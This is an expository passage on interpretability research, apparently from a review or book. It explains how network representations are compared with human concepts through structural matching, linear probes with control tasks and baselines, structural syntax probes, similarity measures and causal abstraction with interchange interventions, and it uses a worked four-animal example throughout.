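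In *RankAlign*, Zhao, Fiorucci and Ballan (2026) replace each similarity with its rank before searching for a pairing. They prove that if two systems rank all the similarities among three or more items in the same order, with no ties, the true pairing fits better than any other. If the orders differ somewhat, the best-fitting pairing may be wrong, but the relabelling needed to correct it changes the structure by at most twice the mismatch between the systems.

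We can apply this limit to the four animals by measuring mismatches and changes as the square root of the sum of the squared rank differences. The human and network ranks differ by one place on two pairs, so the mismatch is √2, or about 1.41, and the limit is about 2.83. Exchanging the robin with the eagle and the trout with the shark moves four of the human ranks by one place each. This is a change of 2, so the limit doesn't rule this pairing out. Exchanging only the eagle and the shark is a change of about 8.2, so the limit rules that pairing out. The limit leaves four of the 24 pairings, the same four as in the table. How closely a network has to match people therefore depends on the domain. A rough match may be enough to identify every item in an irregular domain, but a much closer match may fail in a nearly symmetrical one.

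### Word vectors in different languages

Before researchers compared networks with people in this way, they used structural matching to translate words. If English and Spanish word vectors have nearly the same arrangement, aligning the two sets should match words with their translations. *IsoVec* (2022) calls this premise the "approximate isomorphism assumption" and notes that researchers describe one space as "more isomorphic" to another, although in mathematics two structures are either isomorphic or not.

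Søgaard later cited such dictionaries as evidence that language models have a form of reference, but he had helped to show their limits. *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2018), which he wrote with colleagues, treated word vectors as graphs that link words to one another. Two graphs counted as approximately isomorphic if they matched exactly after a few words were removed. The graphs generally failed this test. How well the dictionaries worked depended heavily on the language pair, whether the texts were comparable, and the settings used to compute the vectors.

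The review *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a later method found an alignment even for languages as different as English and Finnish, although methods without translated examples still do worse than methods with them. A search can therefore recover many correct pairs from structures that aren't isomorphic.

### Colours

Kawakita and colleagues applied Gromov-Wasserstein matching to their ratings of 93 colours. They asked two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to rate the same pairs on the same scale. The models received each colour as a hex code, a string of letters and digits that specifies a screen colour. The matching search used 500 starting points. The table compares each system with people who have typical colour vision.

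| System | Spearman correlation | Matching rate | Colours right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% | 85 |
| LAB coordinates | 0.71 | 4.3% | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% | 11 |
| RGB coordinates | 0.60 | 5.4% | 5 |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% | 7 |
| Chance | 0 | 1.1% | 1 |

GPT-4's ratings correlate with people's only slightly better than the LAB coordinates do, but the search paired 85 colours correctly for GPT-4 and only four for LAB. GPT-3.5 has a lower correlation than LAB but a higher matching rate, and many of its wrong matches were between similar colours. GPT-4's ratings therefore can't be a simple copy of either set of coordinates. A perfectly even colour wheel would have the same problem as the circle of months, so the ratings of people and GPT-4 must also share many irregularities.

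The low rate for LAB is harder to interpret. The Gromov-Wasserstein search, unlike Spearman's correlation, is sensitive to stretching of the distances, so some of the failure could come from how people used the rating scale.

The GPT-4 result is also based on the model's answers, since Kawakita and colleagues couldn't examine its activation vectors. They say it remains unclear whether its internal representations of colour are similar to people's. They also note that the participants came from an English-speaking region and that the models probably learned mostly from English text, so the match might be weaker for speakers of other languages.

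### Objects

In *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) took activation vectors from the last layers of 24 trained and three untrained image networks. They compared these vectors with an embedding fitted to people's odd-one-out choices for all 1,854 THINGS objects.

Most of the trained networks had similar RSA scores. The correlation with people was about 0.4 for classifiers trained on labelled pictures and for most of the self-supervised networks, which learn from pictures without labels or captions. It was about 0.5 for versions of CLIP. Matching rates differed much more. The search paired around 20% of the objects correctly for several versions of CLIP and 26.2% (about 486 objects) for the best version. Some classifiers reached about 10%. No self-supervised network did better than chance (0.05%).

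Takahashi and colleagues also counted how often an object was matched to the right one of 20 broad categories, such as animals, tools or vehicles. The best versions of CLIP did this about half the time, while the self-supervised networks did it about 15% of the time, which is roughly chance. Yet when the team clustered each network's vectors, most of the self-supervised networks' clusters agreed with the human categories about as well as the classifiers' clusters did. A network can thus keep animals together and vehicles together without placing the two groups where people do. The search could then match whole categories wrongly, as in the four-animal pairing that gives every bird a fish's vector.

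The team concludes that information from language is important for a fine-grained match. The evidence is suggestive, because the networks also differed in design and in the pictures they learned from. Many of the classifiers and versions of CLIP were also at chance in the solution with the lowest Gromov-Wasserstein distance. For most of these networks, one of the other 500 solutions matched around 10% of the objects correctly, while the best self-supervised network reached only 1.46% by the same measure. A solution with a higher distance can therefore have more correct pairs, but researchers can identify it only by checking the labels, so its accuracy isn't a result of matching by structure alone.

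### Pictures and words

A language model's vectors can replace human ratings, but the comparison with human concepts is then indirect, because the vectors reflect how people write about things. Schnaus and colleagues averaged an image network's vectors over many pictures of each class and a language model's vectors over several sentences about the class, then looked for the best pairing between the two sets of averages.

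When matching ten classes, including cats, dogs and aeroplanes, most image networks did better than the 10% expected by chance. DINOv2, a self-supervised network, did best, with 80% accuracy on one collection of pictures and 100% on another. DINOv2 learned from pictures alone, which complicates the conclusion about language. But the tasks are very different, because matching ten classes requires much less detail than matching 1,854 objects.

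Schnaus and colleagues also found accurate matches for some larger sets, mostly with fewer than 40 classes, but they had used the true pairing to choose classes on which the two models agreed. These results show that well-matched sets exist, but not how well the method would work on a set chosen without the true pairing.

Zhao and colleagues replaced similarities with ranks and tested their method on all 100 classes of the picture collection CIFAR-100, where chance accuracy is 1%. Accuracy rose from 15% to 79% with the search method that Schnaus and colleagues had developed, and from 1% to 69% with a soft-assignment method. The models therefore shared much of the structure, but differences in the size of the similarities had hidden it. The full method also uses each item's ranking of its neighbours, so the overall ranks may not account for the whole gain. Also, although the search received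 no pairs, the image network in these tests was CLIP, which had been trained on many pictures paired with captions.

Other methods match pictures with captions without using classes. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reran a later method from the team behind the ten-class study, which matches clusters of pictures with clusters of captions and then refines a rotation between the two spaces. The pictures and captions came from separate halves of a collection, so no picture's own caption was included. When the method was tested on 40,504 new pictures with captions, about 4% of the candidates, or roughly 1,600, were on average still closer than the right one. The alignment was good enough to classify 70% of pictures correctly when there were ten classes, but usually not good enough to find a picture's own caption.

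### Translating between text embeddings

Text embedding models turn a whole passage into one vector, and different models can give the same passage unrelated vectors. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a system, vec2vec, to translate one model's vectors into another's. It learned from about a million passages for each model, with no passage in both sets. The training rewarded translations that were hard to distinguish from the second model's real vectors, that returned to the original vector when translated back, and that preserved the similarities between passages.

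The team tested each translated vector by finding the nearest of 8,192 real vectors. Between models built on different base networks, the nearest vector belonged to the right passage 82% to 100% of the time, compared with about 0.01% for guessing. Gromov-Wasserstein, the best conventional matching method for these pairs, got almost none right, even though it had vectors of the same passages from both models. But it had far fewer vectors to work with. When Jha and colleagues cut one side of vec2vec's training data to 10,000 vectors, its accuracy in one test fell from 92% to 1%. So if a Gromov-Wasserstein search fails on a few thousand items, that is weak evidence that two systems have different structures.

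The translations were less reliable outside ordinary text models. For translations to or from CLIP, accuracy ranged from 0% to 72%, and between some models it was as low as 1% on medical records. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. The results concern agreement among models, which could share a structure that people don't have.

*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) found a similar result for people. It fitted an embedding to each person's brain responses to photographs and translated between individuals by rotation, without using information about which responses belonged to the same picture. This suggests that people share enough visual structure to provide a fairly stable target for comparison with networks.

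### Why a match is stronger evidence than a correlation

The network that registers only sky or water can't tell the two birds or the two fish apart. Its correlation with the human ratings is 0.83, but eight of the 24 pairings fit equally well. On average, these pairings match one animal in four correctly, which is the chance level. The correlation is high because the network separates the two groups, but the matching test also requires distinguishing the animals within each group.

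Newman's objection is also weaker against this test, because the researcher fixes the relation in advance and can't choose the pairing to suit the result. Even a modest matching rate can then be hard to explain by chance.

Matching can succeed without an isomorphism, because the true pairing only has to fit better than the others, even if it gets many comparisons wrong. GPT-4's correlation with people was 0.77, so it often ordered pairs of colours differently from them. The four-animal network passes the Gromov-Wasserstein test with a matching rate of 100%, although it fails the exact test of order.

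A successful match could also come from something other than the concepts. Schnaus and colleagues found that even untrained networks and raw pixel values fitted a language model's structure better with the correct pairing than with shuffled pairings, although the fit was weaker than for trained networks. They suggest that related things often appear against similar backgrounds, such as green landscapes behind animals. If every kind of animal had its own typical background, and similar animals had similar backgrounds, all the animals could be paired correctly using a network that represented only the background.

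## Linear probes

To train a linear probe, a researcher chooses one label that people give the items, such as whether an animal is a bird, and fits a simple formula to predict it from the activation vectors. If the formula also works on new items, the layer contains information about that label. Similarity analysis and unsupervised matching, by contrast, use the network's distances unchanged.

### How a probe works

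A probe gives each activation vector x a score,

score = w·x + b,

where w·x means multiplying each unit's activation by a weight and adding the results, and b is a constant. For a yes-or-no label, a positive score means yes. For a scale such as latitude, the score is the prediction itself. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far along it a vector lies.

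Training finds the weights and the constant that minimise

Σ (y_i − w·x_i − b)² + λ Σ w_k²,

where y_i is the label of item i (1 for yes and −1 for no). The first sum is the loss, which measures how far the scores are from the labels. The second is a form of regularisation. It penalises large weights, which stops the probe from relying on tiny differences between vectors, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Many classifiers use a loss based on probabilities instead.

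The researcher then tests the probe on items held out from training. The usual measure for a scale is R², the share of the variation that the probe explains. R² is 1 for a perfect probe, 0 for one that does only as well as always guessing the average, and negative for one that does worse.

In the four-animal network, the second unit is 0 for both birds and 5 for both fish. The first unit is 2 for the eagle and 3 for the shark, but 0 for the robin and the trout. One probe can therefore separate birds from fish perfectly, and another can separate top predators from the other animals.

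Neither success requires the network's distances to match people's. Multiplying the first unit by four greatly lowers the rank correlation with the human ratings, but both distinctions remain perfectly separable. Swapping the eagle's and the shark's vectors reverses the order of the distances, yet the first unit still distinguishes the top predators. A successful probe shows that a linear formula can recover one labelled distinction or one ordered scale, but not that the network preserves the concept's relations to other concepts, such as whether birds are closer to fish than to furniture.

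A failed probe is also weak evidence. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), failure shows only that the property isn't linearly decodable at the chosen point in the network. After the swap, for example, no linear probe can separate the birds from the fish, but a formula that also uses the product of the two units can.

### Why almost any labelling fits

A linear probe can fit 14 of the 16 ways to label four animals yes or no, including arbitrary ones that separate one animal from the other three. The other two group the robin with the shark and the eagle with the trout. The probe can't fit these because the line from the robin to the shark crosses the line from the eagle to the trout, and the crossing point would have to be on both sides of the probe's straight boundary.

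A linear probe can fit even the last two labellings if we add a third unit, the unconnected one from the discussion of similarity scores. That unit is 10 for the eagle and the trout and 0 for the robin and the shark, so a cut-off of 5 separates the two pairs, although the unit has no effect on the network's output.

A probe on d units has d + 1 adjustable numbers, the d weights and the constant. Each item adds one equation, w·x_i + b = y_i. If there are at most d + 1 items and their vectors are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on), these equations have a solution for every set of labels. A layer with 4,096 units gives the probe 4,097 adjustable numbers, so the probe can fit any labelling of 1,000 concepts perfectly, or any list of 1,000 scores, even a random one. With 8,194 items, twice the number of adjustable numbers, the probe can still separate half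 of all possible yes-or-no labellings.

Perfect accuracy on the training items therefore proves nothing in such a layer. A held-out test is harder to pass. For the four animals, we can train an unregularised probe on three, predict the fourth, and repeat this for each animal.

| How the labels divide the animals | Labellings | A probe can fit all four | Held-out animals predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
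| Birds and fish | 2 | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| Top predators and others | 2 | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| One animal and the other three | 8 | Yes | 1 of 4 |
| Robin and shark, eagle and trout | 2 | No | 0 of 4 |
| Same label for all | 2 | Yes | 4 of 4 |

Apart from the trivial case where all the animals have the same label, only the two meaningful distinctions pass. But six of the 16 labellings pass in total, so a random labelling would pass more than a third of the time. A convincing test needs many more held-out items.

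### Control tasks and selectivity

Testing a probe on new sentences is also not enough, because many of the same words will have appeared in the training sentences. The probe could learn to recognise each word and memorise its usual label.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can memorise. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and used the same tag for that word in every sentence. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help predict these tags. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

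| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe with a hidden layer learned random tags almost as well as real ones, so its score of 97.3% is poor evidence that ELMo's vectors encode grammar. On a second task, predicting which word each word depends on, the probe did slightly better with the control labels (93.0%) than with the real ones (92.3%). Dropout, the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, didn't reliably help. Smaller hidden layers and penalties on large weights helped, but only at some settings.

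Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's lead in accuracy may arise because a probe can identify the word itself more easily from that layer.

The method assumes that success on random tags is due to the probe and not to the vectors. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption because, if it held, the probe should be able to learn the tags from any vectors. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, the paper's own probing method was the least selective of those it compared, although its other results suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who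 already has the vectors. A probe scores worse on this measure when the labels are harder for it to extract.

### Choosing the right baseline

A control has to preserve any shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to distinguish successful from failed states in a model's step-by-step reasoning. Success depended partly on how far the reasoning had progressed, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better than this control.

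*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, rejected control tasks and instead used training and test sets with no words in common, so that memorised labels would not help on the test.

Selectivity can be negative even if the vectors contain the information. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity for a word's grammatical depth in the sentence and its distance from the word it depends on. Both properties depend more on the sentence than on the word, so memorising one random label per word was easier for a probe than predicting either property. Selectivity stayed below zero throughout the language models' training but rose steadily, which suggests that the models were learning something relevant.

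Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe with two reference points. The floor is the score that simple features of the input already achieve, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The probe's normalised score is

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

If the floor is 0.6 and the ceiling is 1, a raw score of 0.6 is no better than the simple features alone would achieve. Garg calculated floors for several published probes of language models and of the board-game network Othello-GPT. The scores are accuracies, except for New York, where they are R² values.

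| What the probe predicts | Floor | Published probe |
|---|---|---|
| Location within New York City | 0.33 | 0.22–0.36 |
| Othello squares as black, white or empty | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Othello squares as "mine", "theirs" or empty | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| A chat user's age, gender, education and status | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |

The New York baseline used fragments of the place names, which often include a borough or a street number. The Othello baseline recorded who had placed each disc but ignored later flips, which change a disc's colour. The linear probe for black and white did worse than this baseline, while the probe for "mine" and "theirs" did much better. The network's vectors therefore do reflect the flips, but they represent each disc's colour relative to the player whose turn it is.

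For the truth probes, wording alone gave an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99 within the number comparisons, so a high score there would be weak evidence. Transfer to translations is much better evidence, because the wording learned from the number comparisons doesn't help there. The user probes are inconclusive because the conversations came from role-play designed to reveal the attributes. Garg couldn't estimate the ceilings for these probes and set them all to 1, and a better baseline might raise some of the floors.

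### Probes for place and time

A probe for latitude tests an ordered relation, since one place can be farther north than another. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on Llama-2's activations for the names of places and historical figures. The probes predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.88 to 0.91 and years of death with an R² of 0.79 to 0.84. Gurnee and Tegmark called such representations the basic ingredients of a world model.

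In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the test with word embeddings, which ignore context. He averaged the vectors of the words in each name. He also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which learns a vector for each Wikipedia article, so it can distinguish places or people with the same name.

| Vectors | R² for latitude and longitude | Correlation within countries | R² for year of death |
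|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 and 0.55 | 0.07 and 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one per article | 0.79 and 0.79 | 0.25 and 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 and 0.81 | 0.21 and 0.13 | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 and 0.90 | 0.36 and 0.24 | 0.82 |

The Llama-2 probe placed half the locations within about 760 km of their true positions, compared with about 2,450 km for the article-vector probe. But the R² values mostly measure whether a probe puts places in the right country. Guessing the average location of each place's true country would give an R² of about 0.96. Within countries, even the Llama-2 probe's predictions were only weakly correlated with the true positions.

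When the held-out places came from a continent missing from the probe's training data, every representation did worse than guessing the average coordinates. This shows that the high scores depended on having training examples from the same regions. The models could still have a map, since a linear probe trained on one part of a curved map could extrapolate badly to the rest.

The article vectors had some advantages over Llama-2. Barenholtz supplied the identity of each place or person, which a language model has to infer from the name, and the vectors came from Wikipedia, which was also the source of the place and person data. He takes the result to show what fixed word associations can achieve, but doesn't conclude that language models lack an internal model of the world.

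He found a similar result for emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues' work on Claude used stories that avoided naming the emotion, but a story that avoids the word "grief" can still contain other words that usually come with grief. With new stories written under the same rule, averaged word vectors identified the right one of 12 emotions 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing.

*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) used probes to recover the positions of objects in artificial scenes. Word associations are a less plausible explanation for this result, because the word "cup" doesn't determine where a cup is.

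### Structural probes for syntax trees

A probe can also test relations between items directly. Linguists often describe a sentence as a tree in which each word except the main one depends on another. In "robins see eagles today", for example, "see" is the main word and the other three depend on it. The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links between them, so "robins" is one link from "see" and two from "eagles".

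Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for a matrix B that makes

|B(h_i − h_j)|² ≈ the number of links between words i and j,

where h_i and h_j are the words' activation vectors. Training reduces the average error over all the pairs of words in many sentences. The same matrix has to work for every sentence, including those in the test.

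The distance is squared because ordinary distances can't represent every tree. "Robins" and "eagles" should each be 1 from "see" and 2 from each other, which puts "see" halfway between them. The same reasoning puts "see" halfway between "robins" and "today". "Eagles" and "today" would then have to be at the same point, although they should be 2 apart. With squared distances, we can put "see" at the origin and each of the other words one unit along its own axis. The squared distance between any two of those words is then 1 + 1 = 2.

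Researchers score the probe by building a minimum spanning tree from the predicted distances and counting how many of its links are correct. Hewitt and Manning found suitable matrices for ELMo and BERT, another early language model, but not for their baselines. *Derivational Probing* (2025) summarises later versions, which used nonlinear maps or allowed only certain kinds of matrix. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) added angles, which indicate the type of link, such as subject or object. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) still uses structural probes but scores each type of link separately.

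Probes that are accurate on average can still make systematic mistakes. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. The probes tended to link words that were close together in the sentence. A distance of three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. Nouns in between, as in "the mouse by the cat moves", also misled the probes, and for very deeply nested links they did no better than the network's original distances. The predictability of the words had little effect. Overall, the probes still found links far more accurately than the original distances did.

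Even an accurate syntax tree recovered by a probe may not explain how well a model handles grammar. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compared the scores of several syntax probes with models' results on grammatical tests and found no broad relationship between the two.

### Circles and curves

Some relations don't fit on a straight line. Suppose a network places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle, so that Sunday is next to Monday. If we number the days from Monday (1) to Sunday (7), the best linear probe predicts the numbers with an R² of only 0.66. It puts Sunday at 5.0, between Thursday (4.0) and Friday (5.8), because it projects the circle onto a single direction, which puts days from opposite sides of the circle near each other.

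Two directions are enough to recover the circle. If k is the number of the day, a researcher can train one probe to predict cos(2πk/7) and another to predict sin(2πk/7). Together, the predictions give a position on the circle, where consecutive days are next to each other, including Sunday and Monday.

In a real network, a single direction might also succeed, which could be misleading in a different way. Karkada and colleagues found that the circle of months comes with smaller waves, or "overtones", that repeat more than once a year. The vectors therefore vary in more than two dimensions, and linear probes can use the extra ones to recover positions in time and space. If the vectors for the seven days are in general position, six dimensions are enough for a probe to fit the numbers 1 to 7 perfectly. The probe's success would then suggest a line with Monday and Sunday at opposite ends, although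 they are neighbours in the network.

Karkada and colleagues also describe open curves for historical years and curved sheets for maps, and cite evidence of similar shapes for colour, temperature and age. To test for such structures, researchers have to examine the distances between items or fit a probe with a matching shape, because a high R² for one direction isn't enough to show that they exist.

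### Fitting a network to human similarity judgements

Instead of one label, researchers can fit a linear map to people's similarity judgements. In their first study of odd-one-out choices, Muttenthaler and colleagues multiplied each image network's vectors by a square matrix W. The similarity of two images became S(i,j) = (Wx_i)·(Wx_j), and the predicted probability that people would keep a and b together, with c as the odd one out, was

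exp S(a,b) / (exp S(a,b) + exp S(a,c) + exp S(b,c)).

Training adjusted W to maximize the probability of people's actual choices, with a penalty on large entries. The test used objects that did not appear in training.

The fitted matrices substantially improved the networks' agreement with people. The best networks, trained on images with text or on a very large image collection, matched about 60% to 61.5% of people's choices. The ceiling was about 67%, and an embedding fitted directly to the human choices reached about 64%. The matrices also improved the networks' correlation with two other sets of human judgements, in which people arranged pictures on a screen.

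It's less clear whether this human-like structure was already in the network or came from the fit. In the four-animal network, a fitted map has little freedom. Any linear map of the two units that puts the eagle closer to the shark than the robin is to the trout also puts the eagle farther from the trout than the robin is from the shark. People agree with the first ordering but not the second, so a map that fixes the network's one mistake creates another. If a third unit is added so that the four animals no longer lie in one plane, a linear map can arrange them in any way, so it could reproduce people's order or its exact reverse.

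That freedom can't explain the results of Muttenthaler and colleagues, because their matrices also worked on new objects and on judgements from a different task. The networks also still differed after fitting. AlexNet, for example, was among the worst for almost every human concept, although its probe was fitted to the same human data. The networks' vectors must therefore have contained information that the fit could use.

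The human arrangement of that information came partly from the fit. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) applied a similar matrix to the vectors of a version of CLIP, and only 12.2% of images kept the same nearest neighbour. A second transformation, which also tries to preserve each image's neighbourhood, raised the figure to 76.3%. It agreed with people only slightly less, so most of the improvement in agreement didn't require new neighbours. The human judgements had mainly changed how the broad categories were arranged.

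The networks thus had much of the information needed for a human-like arrangement, but people's choices determined the weight of each direction. So a high score after fitting shouldn't count as evidence that the original distances matched people's.

### How similarity measures relate to probes

Similarity scores and probes seem to ask different questions, but some common scores are averages over many probes. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, prove this for linear CKA and several related measures. For CKA, the argument runs as follows:

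1. Let X be a table with one activation vector per row, after subtracting the average vector. Let z be a list with one target value per item, such as 1 for birds and −1 for fish.
2. Choose the weights that make the predictions line up with the targets as well as possible, with a penalty on large weights. Up to a constant factor, the best weights are Xᵀz.
3. The predictions are then XXᵀz, or Kz, where K is the table of dot products between items.
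4. A second system, with table L, gives the predictions Lz. The agreement between the two systems on this task is the dot product of Kz and Lz.
5. Average the agreement over random targets that are independent of one another, with mean 0 and variance 1. All products of targets for different items average to zero, which leaves Σ K(i,j) L(i,j).
6. Divide by the square root of the product of each system's average agreement with itself. The result is exactly linear CKA.

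Penalizing the size of the predictions, instead of the weights, leads to a different score, based on canonical correlation analysis. With both penalties, the average squared difference between the predictions gives a measure called GULP.

A high CKA therefore means that linear probes on two systems make similar predictions, averaged over random targets. But most random targets don't correspond to any human concept, and the average gives more weight to features that vary a lot. In the four-animal network, the squared size of the predictions is about 15 times larger for telling birds from fish than for telling top predators from other animals, so a disagreement about top predators would hardly lower the score. Harvey and colleagues also show how to find the target on which two systems agree least, which could reveal such a disagreement.

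The choice of decoder also matters. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) argue in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that two representations can appear different with a restricted decoder but identical with a more flexible one. They also show that two systems can support the same task while containing different information about the input, since each can discard different details that the task doesn't need.

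Researchers can directly compare two systems' decoders for a particular concept. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) trained linear classifiers to separate pairs of categories, such as cars and chairs, and correlated different systems' scores for the same images. Two systems can both classify almost every image correctly yet disagree about which are borderline. The average correlation was about 0.57 between recordings from two monkeys' visual areas, but only 0.29 between the monkeys and 43 image networks. More accurate networks tended to match the monkeys less well.

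Comparisons of this kind can also be unreliable when the representations have many dimensions and there are few images. Many different directions then separate the categories about equally well, and small amounts of noise can determine which one the classifier uses. As a result, even two systems with the same underlying representation could appear to disagree. To reduce this risk, Qian and colleagues first reduced every system's representation to 25 dimensions.

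## Testing by intervention whether the network uses the structure

Probes and similarity scores can both detect distinctions that no later layer uses, such as the one made by the unconnected third unit in the four-animal example. To test whether a network uses a distinction, researchers change the network's activations and check whether the output changes as expected.

Millière and Buckner give an example from grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", a language model should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is". A probe may detect from the activations that the subject is plural, but this evidence is only correlational. In 2022, Karim Lasri and colleagues erased the information about grammatical number from a model's activations, and the model became worse at matching verbs to their subjects, so it had been relying on that information.

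A more specific test replaces the information instead of erasing it. If we copy the value for "plural" from another sentence's activations into those of a singular sentence, the model should switch from "is" to "are". The theory of causal abstraction specifies which predictions of this kind an explanation must get right.

### Causal abstraction

Suppose the four-animal network has one more layer, which answers "Is it a top predator?" It answers yes if the first unit is above 1, and no otherwise. We can describe this with a causal model, a set of variables in which some determine others. The animal determines whether P ("it is a top predator") is true, and P determines the answer.

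To compare the network with the causal model, we need a map from the network's activations to the model's variables. Here, P is true if the first unit's activation is above 1. The second unit doesn't correspond to anything in the causal model.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define an exact match by comparing two routes. We can intervene on the network, let it run, and translate the result into the variables of the causal model. Or we can translate the intervention first and carry it out in the causal model. Both routes must end with the same values:

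τ(Run(N, i)) = Run(M, ω(i))

N is the network, M is the causal model, and i is an intervention on the network. Run gives all the values that result from an intervention. τ translates the network's activations into values of the causal model's variables, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the causal model. The equation must hold for every intervention that ω can translate.

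For example, we can set the robin's first unit to 2. The network then outputs yes, and τ maps the result to "P is true, and the answer is yes". We can also use ω to map the intervention to "make P true" and apply that to the causal model, which also outputs yes.

As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, we can't tell from exactness where the network represents each variable, because τ can mix all the units. Constructive abstraction is a stricter condition that gives each variable its own set of units. These sets can't overlap, but they can leave some units out. In the example, the first unit belongs to P and the second belongs to no variable.

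### Interchange interventions

In an interchange intervention, researchers run the network on two inputs, called the base and the source, and replace some of the activations from the base with the corresponding activations from the source. The replacement values are therefore ones the network itself produced. Researchers could instead set a unit to any number, but extreme values might reveal little about how the network normally works.

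With the robin as the base and the shark as the source, swapping the first unit gives the vector (3,0). The causal model predicts yes, because the shark is a top predator, and the network does answer yes. The prediction is right for all 16 combinations of base and source, including those that pair an animal with itself. (No real animal produces the vector (3,0), so an interchange intervention can still create unfamiliar combinations of familiar values.)

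Swapping the second unit never changes the answer. A probe can use this unit to separate birds from fish perfectly, but the network doesn't use that distinction to answer the question.

A second network could have the same activation vectors but a different final layer, one that answers yes for a bird if the first unit is above 1, but for a fish only if it is above 2.5. This network is also right about all four animals, because the shark's first unit is 3, but the swaps give different results for the two networks.

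| Source of the first unit | Answer when the base is a bird | Answer when the base is a fish |
|---|---|---|
| Robin or trout (0) | No | No |
| Eagle (2) | Yes | No, although the causal model predicts yes |
| Shark (3) | Yes | Yes |

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the prediction. Here it is 14/16, or 87.5%, because the two swaps that put the eagle's value into the trout or the shark fail. The network does not have a single predator variable that works the same way for birds and fish, although its ordinary accuracy is 100%.

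Interchange intervention accuracy is one form of approximate abstraction. In Geiger and colleagues' general definition, a researcher chooses how to measure the similarity between the results of the two routes, how much weight to give each intervention, and how to combine the scores. Researchers usually average the scores, but an earlier definition uses the largest mismatch. By that standard, the second network does as badly as one that fails every swap. The score also depends on which swaps are tested, and the same network would score 100% if we tested only birds as bases.

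### Variables spread over several units

A network can spread a concept across several units. If we rotated the four animals' vectors by 45 degrees and adjusted the final layer to match, the network would give the same answers, but each unit would mix information about predators with information about fish. Swapping one unit would then transfer some of both. To transfer only one, researchers can undo the rotation, swap the first coordinate, and rotate the result back.

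In a real network, researchers have to find the rotation. A method called distributed alignment search starts with an arbitrary rotation and adjusts it until the network's outputs after swaps match the causal model's predictions as closely as possible. Because the search fits the rotation to the desired results, just as training a probe fits its weights to labels, researchers need to test the rotation on swaps that weren't used in the search.

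Geiger and colleagues illustrate the theory with a task about two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. The team built a small network by hand to carry out this algorithm. Three shapes in four positions give 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base with one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources. The network matched the algorithm in every case.

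We can't tell from the weights of a network trained on the same task whether it uses this algorithm. But distributed alignment search found a rotation of its activations under which the algorithm was a constructive abstraction of the network. This is better evidence than a probe that decodes whether the first pair matches, because changing that value inside the network also had the effect on the answer that the algorithm predicts.

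### Capital cities and vector addition

A swap tests whether a network uses a variable, but testing whether it uses a relation between vectors requires a different intervention. Williams discusses an early example from Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), who gave language models the capital of France and asked for the capital of Poland. In certain layers, the models added a particular vector to the activations, which changed the output from "Poland" to "Warsaw".

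The researchers then added the vector from the Polish example while the models were processing other prompts. This changed the output from "China" to "Beijing" and from "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". The same step in activation space therefore often led from a country to its capital. Similarly, in the four-animal network, the step from the robin to the eagle is nearly the same as the step from the trout to the shark.

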